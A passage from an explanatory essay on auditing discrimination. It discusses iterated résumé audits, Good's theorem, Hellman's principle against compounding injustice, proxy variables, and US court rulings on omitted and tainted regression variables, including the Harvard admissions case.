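| Low | 40% | 55% |
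| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| High | 30% | 20% |

The doctor offers screening to 60% of white patients and 20% of Black patients, so total discrimination is 40 percentage points. If the doctor applied the white patients' cut-off to everyone, 45% of Black patients would get screening. On this calculation, the doctor's double standard accounts for 25 points and the nurse's scores for the other 15.

The split changes if the doctor instead applies the Black patients' cut-off to everyone. Then 30% of white patients would get screening, so the double standard accounts for 30 points and the nurse's scores for 10. The direct effect of sex at Berkeley similarly depended on whose choice of departments the analyst held fixed. Bohren and colleagues accept both calculations and also suggest averaging them.

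### Distorted signals and distorted opportunities

The systemic part can come from distorted signals, which make equally able people look different. For example, police may record more of one group's offences. Bohren and colleagues also cite a study by Agan, Cowgill and Gee in which employers treated men and women who disclosed the same past salary about equally. Women had lower past salaries, however, so they did worse overall.

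It can also come from distorted opportunities, which make people who started out equal differ in ability. If an employer gives most of its training to white workers, they may become more productive than Black workers who began with the same skills.

This difference affects what better information can do. A decision-maker can add points back to a signal known to be too low for one group, and can collect better information where a signal is too noisy. But if the group has had less training, even perfect information about people's current skills leaves the gap in place, because the gap in skills is real. (Whether it is wrong to use a disadvantage that someone else caused is a separate moral question.)

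The reference qualification determines whether measured discrimination includes the effects of distorted opportunities. The measure leaves out the effect of unequal training on productivity if the auditor compares people with the same current productivity, but includes it if the auditor compares people who were equally skilled when they started work.

Remedies differ too. Bohren and colleagues point to a rule in French chess that required teams to include a minimum number of women. Women players in France improved, while those elsewhere did not, presumably because clubs now had a reason to train them. A more accurate chess rating would not have improved their play.

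### Three sets of résumés

Bohren and colleagues call their experiment with three sets of résumés an *iterated audit*. It adds a set of résumés shaped by earlier discrimination to the usual comparison of names.

For the December 2023 version of their working paper, Bohren and colleagues recruited 208 hiring managers. Each manager rated four fictitious applicants for an entry-level job from 1 to 10. The researchers used these ratings to match the managers with real job-seekers, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. They took the effect of earlier discrimination from a field study by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which 34% of white applicants and 14% of equally qualified Black applicants got past the first stage of applying for entry-level jobs.

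| Set | Names | Résumés with entry-level experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | White | 2 in 6 |
| B | Black | 2 in 6 |
| C | Black | 1 in 6 |

The reference qualification was everything on the résumé except entry-level experience. Managers rated set C 0.46 points below set A, or 19% of a standard deviation. This gap is the total discrimination. They rated set B 0.08 points below set A, which is the direct part. The remaining 0.39 points, or 84% of the total, is the gap between sets B and C, which came from work experience.

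Sets B and C differed by only one résumé in six, so by the omitted-variable formula, the gap implies that experience raised the managers' rating of an applicant by about 2.3 points, or nearly one standard deviation.

A manager who had heard Pager's two percentages beforehand and took them seriously might have reasoned that a lack of experience was weaker evidence about a Black applicant than about a white one. Such a manager would have rated Black applicants higher than white applicants with the same résumé, but there was no sign of this.

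This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The estimates are imprecise: the systemic part is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the direct part could plausibly be as large as the whole gap. Every manager received the information, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without it. Managers may also have believed that experience makes people better at the job. If so, knowing why a Black applicant lacked it would give them reason to sympathize but not to expect better work. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether managers saw experience as a source of skill or only as a sign of it.

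### Correcting for a known bias

Bohren and colleagues removed that ambiguity in an online experiment. They asked 100 workers to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, and randomly assigned each one to group a or group b. Another 300 participants, called recommenders, saw a noisy score for each worker and predicted how many tables that worker had solved. The score was on average 1 point too high for group a and 1 point too low for group b. The recommenders knew this, had to answer questions about it correctly, and could win $2 for a correct prediction.

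Another 400 participants, called evaluators, made the same predictions. Instead of the score, they saw a recommender's prediction, and they knew the recommender had made it without knowing the worker's group. The table shows how much lower, in points, participants rated workers in group b than equally productive workers in group a.

| | Worker's group hidden | Worker's group shown |
|---|---|---|
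| Recommenders | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Evaluators | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Recommenders who could see the worker's group removed a little under half of the gap, while evaluators removed none. Bohren and colleagues blame *outcome bias*, the tendency to credit results to a person's ability when luck or unfair treatment produced them. They suggest that evaluators may also have assumed the recommenders had already made the correction.

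These conditions were close to ideal. The size of the bias was known, the groups were arbitrary, and nobody had reason to think one was better at counting. A manager reading a real résumé knows much less about how earlier employers treated the applicant, and the résumé usually reflects several people's judgements.

An audit that conditioned on the score would have misread the recommenders' partial correction. Among workers with the same score, recommenders who saw the groups rated group b 0.66 points higher, which looks like discrimination against group a. At equal productivity, group b was still behind. (Another estimate in the working paper, which averages over productivity, puts the direct preference for group b at only 0.07 points, so its size is uncertain.)

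Participants who couldn't see the groups knew just as much about the bias but couldn't correct for it. A decision model that ignores group can't correct for it either. If the model has an accurate target, giving it group membership lets it learn the correction from the data, as the model of sales did when it learned to disregard managers' ratings of women. But if the target is biased, adding group membership makes things worse. Adding it to the hospital's crude model would have done the same damage as adding the clinic.

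Expecting discrimination can also change what people do before anyone judges them. In the working paper's third experiment, 100 participants chose how many tables to complete for pay from two companies. One company added 3 points to its evaluation of anyone in group a and subtracted 3 for anyone in group b, while the other treated the groups alike. Participants chose fewer tables when they were in group b, so even the neutral company paid them about 20% less.

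Bohren and colleagues attribute this to a lower return on effort. But the penalty was a fixed amount, so each extra table earned the same in both groups unless participants thought their bonus couldn't fall below zero. Discouragement or resentment may explain the result better. In either case, an accurate record of the tables completed would not have shown the cause.

### The published experiments

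Bohren and colleagues present different evidence in the 2025 Quarterly Journal of Economics article. They mention only two newer field experiments in its abstract, and a full draft from October 2024 reports these in place of the informed managers and the online experiments. Neither newer experiment tests whether telling people about a variable's history changes how they use it, so that result comes only from the working paper. But the newer experiments give stronger evidence that earlier discrimination affects later decisions.

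In the first, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car businesses where an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps in callbacks.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

An auditor who looked only at experienced applicants would find a gap of 4 points and miss the 12-point gap among beginners, which means that fewer Black applicants get any experience. The difference between the two gaps is significant only at the 10% level. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers surveyed hiring managers, who expected to offer jobs to 55% of the beginners and 71% of the experienced applicants they called back. They also counted local vacancies and found eight in the typical area. They conclude that discrimination in the first round of hiring accounts for nearly half of total discrimination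 in the second.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If everyone applies for eight jobs in each round and the chances are independent, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants find a first job. In the second round, 82% and 62% find one, a gap of 20 points. The difference in experience would produce 9 of those points if employers treated everyone as they now treat Black applicants, but only 4 if they treated everyone as they now treat white applicants. Experience helps Black applicants more because employers discriminate most against beginners, so the "nearly half" figure depends on which group's treatment the calculation applies to everyone.

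The effect of earlier discrimination also depends on the number of vacancies. Hardly anyone gets experience where there are very few jobs, and nearly everyone does where there are very many, so the effect is largest in between. Bohren and colleagues suggest that policies to help people into first jobs should concentrate on areas with a moderate number of vacancies.

In the other field experiment, Bohren and colleagues gave a large language model identical résumés with men's or women's names and had it write a letter of recommendation for each. As in earlier studies of human letters, the language differed by sex. One man "independently spearheaded" projects, for instance, while a woman "reliably developed" software. They then asked 296 managers who recruit for science and technology jobs to rate candidates in three sets: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters with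 the names and pronouns changed, and women with letters written for women.

Managers rated women with women's letters 0.29 standard deviations less likely to be hired than men with men's letters, and offered the men 21% higher wages. When women had the men's letters, the differences were small and statistically insignificant. An audit that compared men and women with the same letters would therefore have cleared the managers and missed nearly all of the disparity.

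Bohren and colleagues also tried to find out which words were responsible. They controlled for measures of language about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, which earlier research had linked to the candidate's sex. The controls removed almost none of the gap, so the managers must have been responding to something else in the letters. Even a manager who knew that letters describe women less favourably would not have known which sentences to discount.

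## Moral arguments for and against using more facts about a person

A manager who distrusts recommendation letters can ignore them or look for other facts about each applicant. The usual moral argument for looking further runs like this:

1. Decision-makers should judge people as individuals.
2. Each relevant fact about a person makes the judgement more individual.
3. So decision-makers should use every relevant fact they can get.

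*Differences that make a difference* describes a well-qualified, ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. She asks a prospective employer not to judge her by her group. An employer that knows only her age and sex may guess that she will leave, but one that also knows her plans and work history has less need to guess, as in the signal model.

Decision-makers also have a selfish reason to want more facts, and there is a mathematical proof of it.

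### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse may know that the champion jockey will ride it, along with many other facts about the race. The horse has one probability of winning given the jockey alone and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer objected to the theory that probability is a fixed logical relation between a statement and some evidence, because under that theory both figures are correct and neither is a better guide to betting.

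The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 with a short theorem, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out. A decision-maker has to choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of an observation. Then

value of acting now = max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

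value of looking first = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ].

Looking first always has at least as much value as acting without looking, because someone who looks can still choose the act they would have chosen anyway, and can switch if the result favours another. The two have equal value only if one act is at least as good as every other whatever the observation shows.

Suppose a lender earns $20 on each repaid loan and loses $80 on each default. It expects 84% of applicants to repay, so lending to everyone earns $4 per applicant (0.84 × 20 − 0.16 × 80). The lender then looks up applicants' postcodes for free. Half the applicants live in the north, where 94% repay, and half in the south, where 74% do. The lender expects to earn $14 on a northerner and lose $6 on a southerner, so it now lends only in the north and earns an average of $7 per applicant.

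The lender gains $3 per applicant. Northerners get the loans they would have got anyway, and every southerner loses a loan, including the 74% who would have repaid. These losses count in the theorem only if the lender cares about them, because the formula includes only the decision-maker's utility.

A lender that does care can look up the postcode and still lend to southerners, so the theorem still holds. This fits the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that fairness should change how people use a prediction, not the prediction itself. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses Good's proof to defend basing beliefs on all one's evidence. He also discusses an apparent conflict with anti-discrimination demands about facts such as an applicant's sex. A person can accept Schurz's rule for beliefs and still refuse to act on some of those beliefs.

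The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The decision-maker chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.
- After the observation, it replaces each P(Hᵢ) with P(Hᵢ | Eₖ), the probability it already gave that hypothesis on that result.
- The observation costs the decision-maker nothing.
- Making the observation doesn't affect the events that determine how well each act turns out.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers the theorem's conclusion clearly false as a general claim and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. The last assumption is weak in decisions about people, because people react to how others judge them. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) describes a vicious cycle in which employers use race to guess at skills, Black workers see less point in acquiring skills, and the guess becomes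 more accurate. A policy of using race could then leave even the employers with a less skilled workforce.

The gain is also only expected, and the decision-maker calculates it from their own probabilities. The hospital that confused spending with need would expect to choose patients better if it knew their clinics, but it would choose worse.

Good's theorem is about gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked about evidence people already have. Good replied that consulting a record is itself an observation, so the same proof applies to evidence already on file. Torsell shows that the idea predates Good's paper. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

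### Is every fact another generalisation?

The young woman's employer still has to generalise after learning that she spent eight years in her last job. Long service predicts loyalty only because other people with long service have tended to stay. Each further fact puts her in a smaller class, and 20 yes-or-no facts create more than a million classes. Most would be empty, so a model would have to estimate her chance of staying from people who share only some of her characteristics.

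The legal scholar Frederick Schauer uses this kind of reasoning to defend many generalisations about groups. If all judgement relies on generalisations, an employer can't be at fault merely for generalising, and critics have to explain what is wrong with a particular generalisation. On this view, the second premise is true only in a modest sense, because more facts make a judgement more specific but don't make it a different kind of judgement.

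The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual as using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Under this definition the argument is valid but unlikely to persuade anyone, because its first premise already amounts to its conclusion. The definition also covers race and sex when they are relevant. A doctor who ignored race when estimating an Asian patient's risk of diabetes would fail to treat that patient as an individual, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the phrase.

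In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals is a form of respect for their autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives, and that it doesn't rule out generalising. It involves giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices they have made, and not assuming that they are bound to choose as others like them have. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he adds that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them.

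On this account, respect takes both a certain attitude and some information. An employer that stops reading once it learns that an applicant left school at 16 won't treat the applicant any better if the file is longer. But an employer that wants to know what the applicant has done since then needs some record of it. The facts that matter most for respect are not always the best predictors. A neighbour's unpaid debts might improve a lender's forecast but reveal nothing about the applicant's own choices. So if "individual" has Eidelson's meaning, the second premise is false for some relevant facts.

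The philosopher Jessie Munton argues that even true generalisations can be misapplied. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how well it carries over to unobserved cases. Suppose the only lenders in a neighbourhood charge 30% interest, and because of that rate only 80% of borrowers repay, whereas 95% would repay at 10%. A new lender offering loans at 10% would be right to believe the 80% figure but wrong to apply it to its own customers. Knowing more about each borrower wouldn't correct this mistake unless the lender also learned the interest rate on the earlier loans.

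### Compounding injustice

The argument against using some accurate facts concerns how people came to have them. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017), the idea goes back to a 1969 American case. A court stopped a company from using a seniority system that in effect kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, develops it into a general principle, which we can set out as follows:

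1. A decision-maker *compounds* an injustice if it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for doing something that makes the victim's harm worse.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
3. Past injustice has caused many of the facts that help to predict how people will behave or perform.
4. So decision-makers have a moral reason not to hold those facts against the victims, even if the facts are accurate.

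Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman called Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial cost to the physical and emotional harm of the abuse. In a less direct case, unjust funding left Aliyah with a poor school, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer may not know or care about her school, but it chose to select people by skill, knowing that some people in its society never had a fair chance to learn.

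The principle doesn't cover everyone who makes a victim worse off. Eidelson recounts Hellman's example of someone who opens a business near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business worsens the harm, but its owner compounds the injustice only if they treat the robbery or the competitor's resulting difficulties as a reason to open there.

Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that is reflected in accurate data. These correspond roughly to the distorted signals and distorted opportunities, respectively, that Bohren and colleagues describe. She expects data collection to improve, which would make the second kind a larger share of the problem.

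Replacing one fact with another may not make a decision fairer. Suppose Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender knows that using income hurts Black applicants, so it uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay may have damaged his credit and his chances of marrying, and discrimination may have damaged his health. Hellman has similar concerns about rent and utility payments, which lenders might use for people with little credit history.

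But she doesn't want lenders to stop looking for new data that would let them lend to more people. By the first premise, using a fact compounds an injustice only when it makes a victim worse off, so a lender doesn't compound one by approving Darnell because of his rent record.

The principle can even favour using a protected attribute. Christopher Slobogin, reviewing Hellman's work on Jotwell, discusses tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, which overstate women's risk if they ignore sex. He takes Hellman to hold that removing sex from these tools would therefore compound injustice, since women have suffered most of the injustice based on sex.

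### Does the principle rule out too much?

Past injustice has probably affected income, education, health, savings and address, so a lender that avoided every fact affected by it might have to choose borrowers by lottery. The problem gets worse if decision-makers should also avoid compounding misfortune. Hellman considers a prisoner, Brett, whose father and brother are both in prison, and asks whether a parole board should count that history against him if it predicts reoffending. His disadvantage need not come from anyone wronging him, but she doesn't reject the view that it matters too.

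Hellman would answer that the principle gives a reason against an act but doesn't forbid it. Someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner is abusive because he was abused himself and leaving will harm him further. Likewise, an employer may have good reason to reject Aliyah for a job where mistakes are dangerous. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall slightly short of the standard for a job or loan.

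This avoids the lottery but gives a lender less guidance, since it will have some reason not to use nearly any covariate. It can still compare covariates by how strong that reason is. Hellman requires only good evidence, not proof, that injustice caused a correlation, and the reason is weaker if the cause is less certain. She also suggests looking for predictors that do less harm to disadvantaged groups. A lender that would lose little accuracy by switching to them has no good excuse for refusing. If it would lose a lot, much of the original accuracy came from the effects of injustice.

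Competition creates some problems that need a law to fix. An insurer that stopped charging abuse victims more could spread the cost over all its customers, but it might lose the others to rivals that still charged victims more. If 20 of 1,000 customers each had $500 of extra expected claims because of abuse, spreading the $10,000 evenly would add $10 to each customer's premium. If a law required every insurer to do this, customers couldn't avoid the $10 by switching.

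### History, hardship and patterns

Eidelson doubts that a fact's history is what makes using it wrong. Suppose a prison releases people early if they do well on a personality test that predicts violence. One prisoner fails because being abused as a child affected his personality. The prison would use the same test if child abuse did not exist, and it does not consider why anyone failed. Eidelson thinks the prison owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their situation.

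He finds the principle more persuasive when a decision-maker uses the injustice itself, as Amy's insurer does. But he thinks people object to such cases mainly because they express the attitude that the abuse is tolerable. He compares them with a case in which someone rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa, who has suffered little racial injustice, because of a generalisation about Black candidates. This seems wrong in the same way, even though the decision doesn't compound an earlier injustice to her.

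In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks people's reactions to Hellman's cases are better explained by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off than by a duty not to compound injustice. For example, two equally poor borrowers may both have suffered discrimination at work, but one has bad credit because of low pay and the other because of gambling. Refusing the first borrower a loan compounds an injustice, while refusing the gambler may not. Both refusals harm someone who is already unjustly worse off, so Lippert-Rasmussen's duty counts against both.

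According to Eidelson, Hellman replied that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong and that his and Hellman's intuitions may simply differ. The disagreement affects what an analyst needs to find out, which is how injustice produced each covariate if history matters, or how badly off the rejected applicants are, whichever facts led to the rejection, if hardship matters.

Eidelson's own argument is about the future effects of unequal opportunity. When opportunities differ sharply by race or sex, people rely on stereotypes, disadvantage becomes concentrated in particular families and neighbourhoods, and each generation has less to pass on. Even a perfect forecast of who would do a job best would help maintain this pattern, so he thinks decision-makers should sometimes depart from it.

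Eidelson adds that real forecasts will usually favour advantaged groups even more than perfect ones would, because the strongest candidates from disadvantaged groups look less like other strong candidates. Whether this happens depends on whether the model takes group into account. Suppose that average quality in the signal model is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and that there are jobs for about 7% of applicants. Group B would get about 8.5% of the jobs if the employer could see everyone's true quality. If the employer sees only one test result per applicant, group B's share falls to about 3% when the employer also uses group, but rises to about 17% when it ignores group. Eidelson's prediction therefore applies better to a model whose covariates together reveal group than to one that relies on a single test.

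His argument also depends on whether a change would help. If a bank relaxed its standards and many of its new Black borrowers lost their homes, the pattern could get worse. The argument would then support the stricter standards, even though they produced a larger raw gap in lending.

### Five tests for a covariate

People who argue about whether to use a covariate often appeal to simpler tests. They may accept it because it predicts the outcome, because it causes the outcome, because the person controls it, because it did not result from a wrong, or because the decision-maker could justify its use to the person. The table shows how these tests apply to an employer's use of criminal records and gaps in employment, and to a lender's use of postcodes and credit scores.

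| Test | Criminal record | Postcode | Credit score | Gap in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome | Yes for reoffending, less clearly for job performance | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Causes the outcome | Mostly no | Partly, through local jobs and house prices | Mostly no | Partly, if skills fade |
| The person controls it | Partly | Only if they can afford to move | Partly | Depends on the reason |
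| No wrong produced it | Doubtful | Doubtful where there is segregation | Doubtful | Depends on the reason |
| Justifiable to the person | If recent and related to the job | Rarely | Usually, if they can correct errors | If they can explain it |

The entries are judgements about typical cases, and many would change with the details.

The easiest test to check is whether a fact predicts the outcome, and this test also excludes the fewest facts. The result depends on which outcome is being predicted. Slobogin calls criminal history a robust predictor of reoffending but doubts that unemployment is. Neither fact necessarily helps much in predicting whether someone would be a good cook.

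Knowing what causes an outcome helps show which correlations will last. Hellman's *Sex Causation and Algorithms* describes three men who get drunk on vodka and water, scotch and water, and gin and water. An observer who blames the water will wrongly predict that the next person to drink a glass of water will get drunk. But a reliable causal link doesn't by itself justify using it. Abuse raises Amy's risk of dying, yet Hellman thinks her insurer shouldn't charge her more because of it.

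The causal test can also conflict with most people's views about lending. When a local factory closes, residents may default because they lose their income, which gives a lender a causal reason to use postcodes. A credit score mainly summarises past behaviour and causes default only indirectly, such as when a low score leads to a higher interest rate. Yet many borrowers would rather have a lender judge them by their own payment history than by their postcode.

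They may be relying on the control test. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that people can't make long-term plans if banks and officials decide for reasons that are arbitrary or impossible to understand. Saving for a deposit, for example, makes little sense if a bank may refuse the mortgage for a reason the borrower couldn't have foreseen. This is an argument for using facts that people know about in advance and can change, such as missed payments. A model with thousands of inputs would fail the test even if each input described something the applicant had done, because nobody could plan around it.

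It can be fair to use a fact that a person can't control, though. Doctors rightly use age to decide whom to screen for diabetes, for example. Nor does having control always make using a fact fair, since someone who chose to leave work to care for a dying parent may still have a good complaint if an employer counts the gap against them. The control test suits penalties and rewards better than medical care.

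Two people can have identical records even if a wrong produced the fact in only one of them. Suppose two applicants each have a one-year gap in employment, one because an employer fired her for being pregnant and the other because he went travelling. Hellman's principle of avoiding compounded injustice gives a new employer a reason to overlook her gap but not his. To apply it, the new employer would have to ask why each of them stopped working, so the principle can require collecting more facts, some of them painful to disclose.

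The test also leaves room for disagreement about criminal records. Slobogin suggests that one could apply Hellman's argument to them because racial injustice has probably led to more offending, as well as more unemployment, among people of colour. Eidelson replies to such arguments that criminal history would surely predict reoffending even if there were no injustice in who has a record. Both claims can be true. The disagreement is over whether a decision-maker should discount a useful fact because of its history.

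The last test is whether the decision-maker could justify its decision to the person it turned down. "You missed six payments this year" is easier to defend than "your neighbours miss payments", even if both predict default equally well. The test also involves comparing the burdens on different people. Amy has a stronger objection to paying $500 than another customer has to paying $10. In a parole decision, potential victims also have serious interests, so a prisoner's objection to the use of his record may be outweighed. This test covers considerations that the other tests leave out, but people who weigh the burdens differently will reach different answers.

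### What makes a variable a proxy

Statistical tests treat a variable as a proxy if it correlates with group membership or picks up part of the effect of group membership in a model. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson thinks that correlation alone is not enough to make a variable a proxy, but that the decision-maker need not intend to discriminate. On her account, an algorithm uses a variable as a proxy when discrimination against the group explains why the algorithm selects the people it does.

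In the insurance example, averaging over group removed the part of the mileage price that stood in for group. But if members of group 1 drive further because of housing discrimination, Johnson's account still gives a reason to call mileage a proxy, because discrimination helps explain who pays the higher prices. That reason would not apply if they drove further because they enjoy weekend trips, even though the correlation between group and mileage would be the same.

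An auditor therefore can't find every proxy in Johnson's sense by examining only the model and its data. The auditor also needs to know why the groups differ, as with the causal definitions of fairness. Hellman's principle depends on similar history, but it also covers wrongs done to individuals. Using Amy's abuse compounds an injustice even if the abuse isn't a proxy for any group.

Proxies also don't fit neatly into the usual division between direct discrimination and indirect discrimination (another name for disparate impact). In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that important cases of algorithmic discrimination through proxies belong to a third kind. A model that never receives race as an input may still sort people largely by race, so its rule is hardly neutral, even though nobody programmed it to treat the races differently.

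### The cost of finding out

Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free for the decision-maker, but not that it is free for the people it describes. The lender that looked up postcodes gained $3 per applicant. If it had gained the same amount by asking for bank statements that each applicant would have paid $5 to keep private, the request would have done more harm than good, even before counting the southerners who lost loans.

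Making disclosure voluntary doesn't fully protect people. Applicants with good bank statements will offer them, and the lender may infer that the rest have something to hide. Some people with ordinary finances will then hand over their statements to avoid that inference, which makes refusing look even worse. The lender may then mistake an applicant who refuses for the sake of privacy for one with large debts.

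Separate facts can also reveal more when combined. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* warns that organisations can build intimate profiles from the data people leave behind when they communicate, travel and buy things. It adds that the people who introduce systems that use this data routinely fail to assess the effects on marginalised people or consult those with relevant experience. Replacing human discretion with an algorithm can make errors harder to fix, because it removes feedback from the people affected.

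Using more facts may harm disadvantaged people more, because public agencies already know more about them. Suppose 10% of families in each of two groups have a drug problem. Families in group B use public clinics that share records with the child-protection agency, so the agency knows about 80% of their cases. Families in group A mostly pay for private treatment, and the agency knows about 20% of theirs. Its records therefore show a problem in 8% of group B's families and 2% of group A's. If the agency adds another public database that raises its share of known cases to 90% in group B but leaves group A's unchanged, its information is more complete, but the false difference between the groups grows from 6 points to 7. Investigating the families it has identified would add more to their files, while most group A families with a drug problem would remain unknown.

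## How the law decides which variables may explain a disparity

When someone sues over a disparity, the court has to decide which differences between the groups count as an explanation. US law has two main kinds of discrimination claim, and each calls for different controls.

### Two doctrines and two regressions

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and the person suing has to prove intent. Disparate impact, the doctrine from the Duke Power case, requires no intent. Federal lending rules contained a typical version until 2026, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposed the change.) It has three steps:

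1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need.
3. The defence fails if the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by less disparate means.

An audit for disparate treatment tries to measure how much weight the decision-maker put directly on group membership. The analyst therefore controls for every other factor the decision-maker really used, whether sensible or foolish, except those chosen as a cover for group membership. An audit for disparate impact comes closer to measuring the gap between equally qualified members of different groups, so the analyst controls only for factors that a business need justifies.

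The table applies this to the earlier examples, assuming that nobody chose the rule in order to exclude a group.

| Rule | Gap in a treatment audit | Gap in an impact audit |
|---|---|---|
| Diploma that has little to do with the job | 0 points | 20 points |
| Lending by area, where area doesn't affect repayment | 0 points | 24 points |
| Lending by area, where area alone determines the chance of repayment | 0 points | 0 points |

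Even in the bottom row, the lender could lose at the third step if another variable predicted repayment equally well with less disparity. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both variables lose all their predictive power when marital status is added to the model, so they were only proxies for divorce. If military service predicted default just as well and was unrelated to marital status, the bank would have to use that instead. Fagan proposes that decision-makers should drop proxies whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. He admits that such a perfect substitute is unlikely, and suggests that the law could cap the strength of proxies when the loss of accuracy is small.

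### Missing controls

The leading case on omitted variables is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Until 1965, North Carolina's agricultural extension service had separate white and Black branches and paid its Black staff less. It then merged the branches, but some of the pay gap remained. In the lawsuit that followed, the federal government's expert found that, among employees with the same education, tenure and job title, Black employees earned $331 a year less than white ones in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

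An appeals court rejected these figures because the regression left out some influences on pay, particularly differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a missing variable normally makes a regression less persuasive but not inadmissible. A plaintiff only has to show that discrimination is more likely than not, and can do so with a regression that leaves out some measurable variables.

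The Court's reasoning about counties followed the omitted-variable formula. Some counties contributed less to salaries, but the government had evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in them, so differences between counties could hardly explain the gap.

The employer's own expert had found a pay gap of $384 for 1975. Adding "quartile rank", a ranking that the service used in setting pay, raised the gap to $475, which strengthened the case against the employer. If a better rank brought higher pay, the formula implies that Black employees ranked higher on average than white employees with the same education, tenure and title.

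The employer also argued that it had no duty to correct pay gaps that began before the law covered it in 1972. The Court replied that every smaller pay cheque was a new wrong. An analyst who controlled for each person's 1971 salary could have made much of the gap disappear, which would have hidden what the Court wanted the employer to correct.

Two years later, in *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, required defendants who object to missing factors to show that including them would weaken the disparity. That seems fair, since employers usually hold the records.

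### Tainted variables

A *tainted variable* is a covariate that may result from the discrimination under investigation. The standard example is academic rank. If a university is slower to promote women and pays people by rank, comparing men and women of the same rank hides the effect of slower promotion on women's pay.

The Second Circuit's decision in *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989) depended largely on whether a model of faculty pay should control for academic rank. The women's statistician, Mary Gray, controlled for experience, doctorates and publications but left out rank, which she considered biased. She found that women earned between $1,036 and $2,277 a year less than her model predicted, depending on the year. The university said that rank was a legitimate reason for paying people differently.

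The trial judge first decided that the women had not proved rank was biased. Their studies of promotion left out important factors and did not show statistically significant differences, while the university's evidence persuaded her. She therefore relied mainly on regressions that included rank. Of the 33 tests of the pay gap these produced, 24 passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. She found these results persuasive but not decisive, and ruled for the university after hearing evidence about individual cases. The appeals court upheld the decision, repeating its view in the Yeshiva case that rank may explain a pay gap as long as discrimination hasn't tainted rank.

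This rule is sensible, but testing promotions for bias takes another regression, and its controls may be tainted too. For example, women may publish less because their department gives them more teaching. The burden of proof also matters, because a small faculty may have too few promotions for a real bias to show up as statistically significant, and the court will then treat rank as a fair control.

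Rank can also be partly tainted. Suppose professors earn $10,000 more than other staff, and pay doesn't otherwise differ. Half the men are professors but only 30% of the women, although a fair process would have promoted 40% of the women. The average pay gap is $2,000. A regression without rank estimates the effect of sex at $2,000, and a regression with rank estimates it at zero. The biased promotions account for $1,000 of the gap, so neither estimate is right.

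### Harvard's personal rating

The best-known dispute about a tainted variable began in 2014, when a group called Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant several ratings, including a *personal rating* for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership, which they judged from essays, recommendations and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

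At the 2018 trial, the economist Peter Arcidiacono testified for the plaintiffs and David Card for Harvard. Both left Harvard's "overall" rating out of their models because staff could take race into account when giving it. They disagreed about whether to include the personal rating.

Card included the personal rating in his model, and being Asian American then had no statistically significant effect on the chance of admission. Without the rating, the same model showed a statistically significant penalty of about a third of a percentage point, when Harvard admitted roughly 6% of applicants.

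Arcidiacono left out the personal rating and found a much larger penalty. In a later paper with Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom, he estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without that penalty. Adding the personal rating reduced the penalty by less than half, so the two economists' other choices must also have mattered a great deal. For example, Card included recruited athletes and the children of alumni, while Arcidiacono's main analysis excluded them because Harvard gave them special preference.

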